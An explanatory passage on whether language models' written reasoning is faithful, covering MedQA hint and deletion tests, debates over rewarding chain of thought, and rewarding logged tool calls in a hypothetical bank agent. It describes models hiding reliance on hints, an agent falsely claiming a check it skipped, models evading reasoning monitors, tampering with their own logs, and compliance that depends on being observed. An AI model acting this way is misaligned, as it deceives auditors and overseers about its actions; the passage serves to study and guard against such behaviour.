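Medical explanations rarely contain a probability and a formula, so testers have to alter the question itself. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 100 questions from the exam benchmark MedQA to test whether models' explanations were faithful, meaning that they reflected what had produced the answer. The models were ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025.

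| Change | What should happen if the stated reasoning drives the answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the words in the question that one reasoning step quoted | The answer changes if it depended on those words | The answer changed for about 10% of steps |
| Put the correct answer at option B in every worked example | The model doesn't drift towards B | The models wrongly chose B in 1–2% of questions |
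| Add a hint that names a wrong option | The model keeps its answer, or says that it relied on the hint | The models chose the hinted option in 74–85% of questions, and two of the three almost never mentioned the hint |

A step can matter even if deleting its evidence doesn't change the answer. For example, one question describes a baby with repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and large vacuoles in certain white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited immune disorder. A doctor who used all four clues would probably reach the same diagnosis from three. Afolabi and colleagues take the result of the deletions as likely evidence of unfaithful explanations, but they acknowledge that deleting one step at a time can't capture how steps work together.

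They also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, most clearly for ChatGPT. For ChatGPT, however, that comparison rests on only 8 wrong answers. The published figures imply that deletions corrected about a third of the attempts on those 8 questions and made about 5% of the attempts on the other 92 wrong. Overall, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 92% to 90% with the deletions. A model might also correct some of its mistakes just by answering the unaltered question again.

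The hints provide much stronger evidence. A wrong hint lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points for ChatGPT, 69 for Claude and 74 for Gemini. Following a hint may be reasonable if the user seems to know the answer, but then the explanation should mention the hint. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases and still chose the hinted option 80% of the time, so mentioning the hint didn't stop Claude from being influenced by it. A program searched the explanations for mentions of the hint and may have missed subtle ones.

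In the bank's case, a hint could be a sales manager's note that a customer is sound. If the model based its decision on the note but cited only the ownership record, its explanation would mislead an auditor about why the bank opened the account.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each concept in a question, such as the patient's demographics or test results, affected a model's answer, and compared this with the influence implied by the model's explanation. A higher score means closer agreement between the two. On 30 MedQA questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, with a 90% credible interval from 0.18 to 0.77, and the more recent GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower. Test results tended to have a large effect on the answers, but the influence implied by the explanations varied. The sample is small and all three models are now old.

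Human ratings can't replace these tests. Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the models' answers to 30 health questions from an online forum. The physicians saw clear differences in quality, while the laypeople rated all three models about equally well. But even the physicians could judge only whether an answer was medically sound, because they couldn't tell from the text how the model had produced it.

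### Whether to reward written reasoning

One argument for rewarding written reasoning is that reviewers need reasons they can check. If a model writes that a patient has no allergies, a doctor can compare that statement with the notes, which isn't possible if the model gives only a verdict. Another is that reasoning can disappear when training rewards only the verdict, as it did in Meta's moderation models. Developers can also teach models to consult rules in writing. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training models to identify the relevant parts of the company's safety policies and reason about them before answering.

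One argument against grading a model's written reasoning is that it may change what the model writes without changing what it does. Suppose the bank's agent writes, "The company looks fine, so I'll skip the register." That sentence is valuable to an auditor. If a judge model marks it down, the agent can improve its score by searching the register or by leaving the sentence out, and leaving it out takes less work. OpenAI relies on such admissions for monitoring, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor when it writes down its intention to cheat.

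OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) sets out initial guidelines for reinforcement learning on the company's most capable models. According to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* (2026), one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This is meant to keep models from learning to evade monitors that read the reasoning.

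Keeping to this rule takes some care. OpenAI had earlier disclosed that graders in some of its training runs had accidentally read the reasoning. Its analysis found no clear sign that the affected models had become harder to monitor, and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. ("CoT" is chain of thought, or written reasoning.) This is some reassurance about limited, accidental grading, but much weaker evidence about training that deliberately rewards the reasoning for thousands of steps.

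The two positions are partly compatible. A developer can use supervised examples to teach a model to reason about rules, then hide the reasoning from the graders during reinforcement learning. The developer could also leave the reasoning ungraded and reward a separate explanation written for the reviewer. This would put the same pressure on the model to please the grader when it writes the explanation, but the developer could check the explanation against the original reasoning.

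Hints could help test whether rewarding a model's reasoning makes its explanations less reliable. A developer could train one copy of the model with the reward and one without, then compare how often each changes its answer because of a wrong hint without mentioning the hint. If the rewarded copy did this more often, a higher rubric score would be a poor reason to trust its explanations.

### What a reward for logged actions leaves open

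A log of tool calls is harder to fake than an explanation because the log is written by the software around the model. Suppose the bank's agent opens an honest company's account in four rollouts, so all four get the same outcome reward. The table compares adding a reward of 1 when the written reasoning describes an ownership check with adding it when the log shows a register search.

| What the agent did | What it wrote | Advantage, reward for text | Advantage, reward for log |
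|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped the check | Admitted skipping it | −1.73 | −1 |
| Skipped the check | Claimed to have done it | +0.58 | −1 |
| Searched and used the result | Described the check | +0.58 | +1 |
| Searched and ignored the result | Described the check | +0.58 | +1 |

A reward based on the agent's text penalises only the rollout that admits skipping the search, and reinforces a false claim to have searched as strongly as a real search. A reward based on the log penalises both rollouts that skipped the search, whatever the agent wrote. The agent also has no reason to hide the omission, since its wording doesn't affect the score.

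This depends on the log being accurate. An agent with broad access to a computer might be able to alter its own records. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also recommends tamper-proof storage for agents' transcripts, such as write-once storage. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Natural Schemers* that trained compliance can also come to depend on whether the model is being observed.

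Neither reward distinguishes the agent that used the ownership record from the one that ignored it. A tester can tell them apart by keeping the application the same and changing the ownership record that the register returns. If the new record names an owner whom the bank must refuse, the agent that uses the record will refuse the account, while the agent that ignores the record will still open the account. A developer can also train on such pairs of cases and give the reward only when the agent decides both correctly.

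The method requires someone to know how the decision should change. This is clear when the register lists a prohibited owner. When findings leave room for judgement, such as mildly reduced kidney function, experts would first have to agree on which findings should change the treatment, and by how much.
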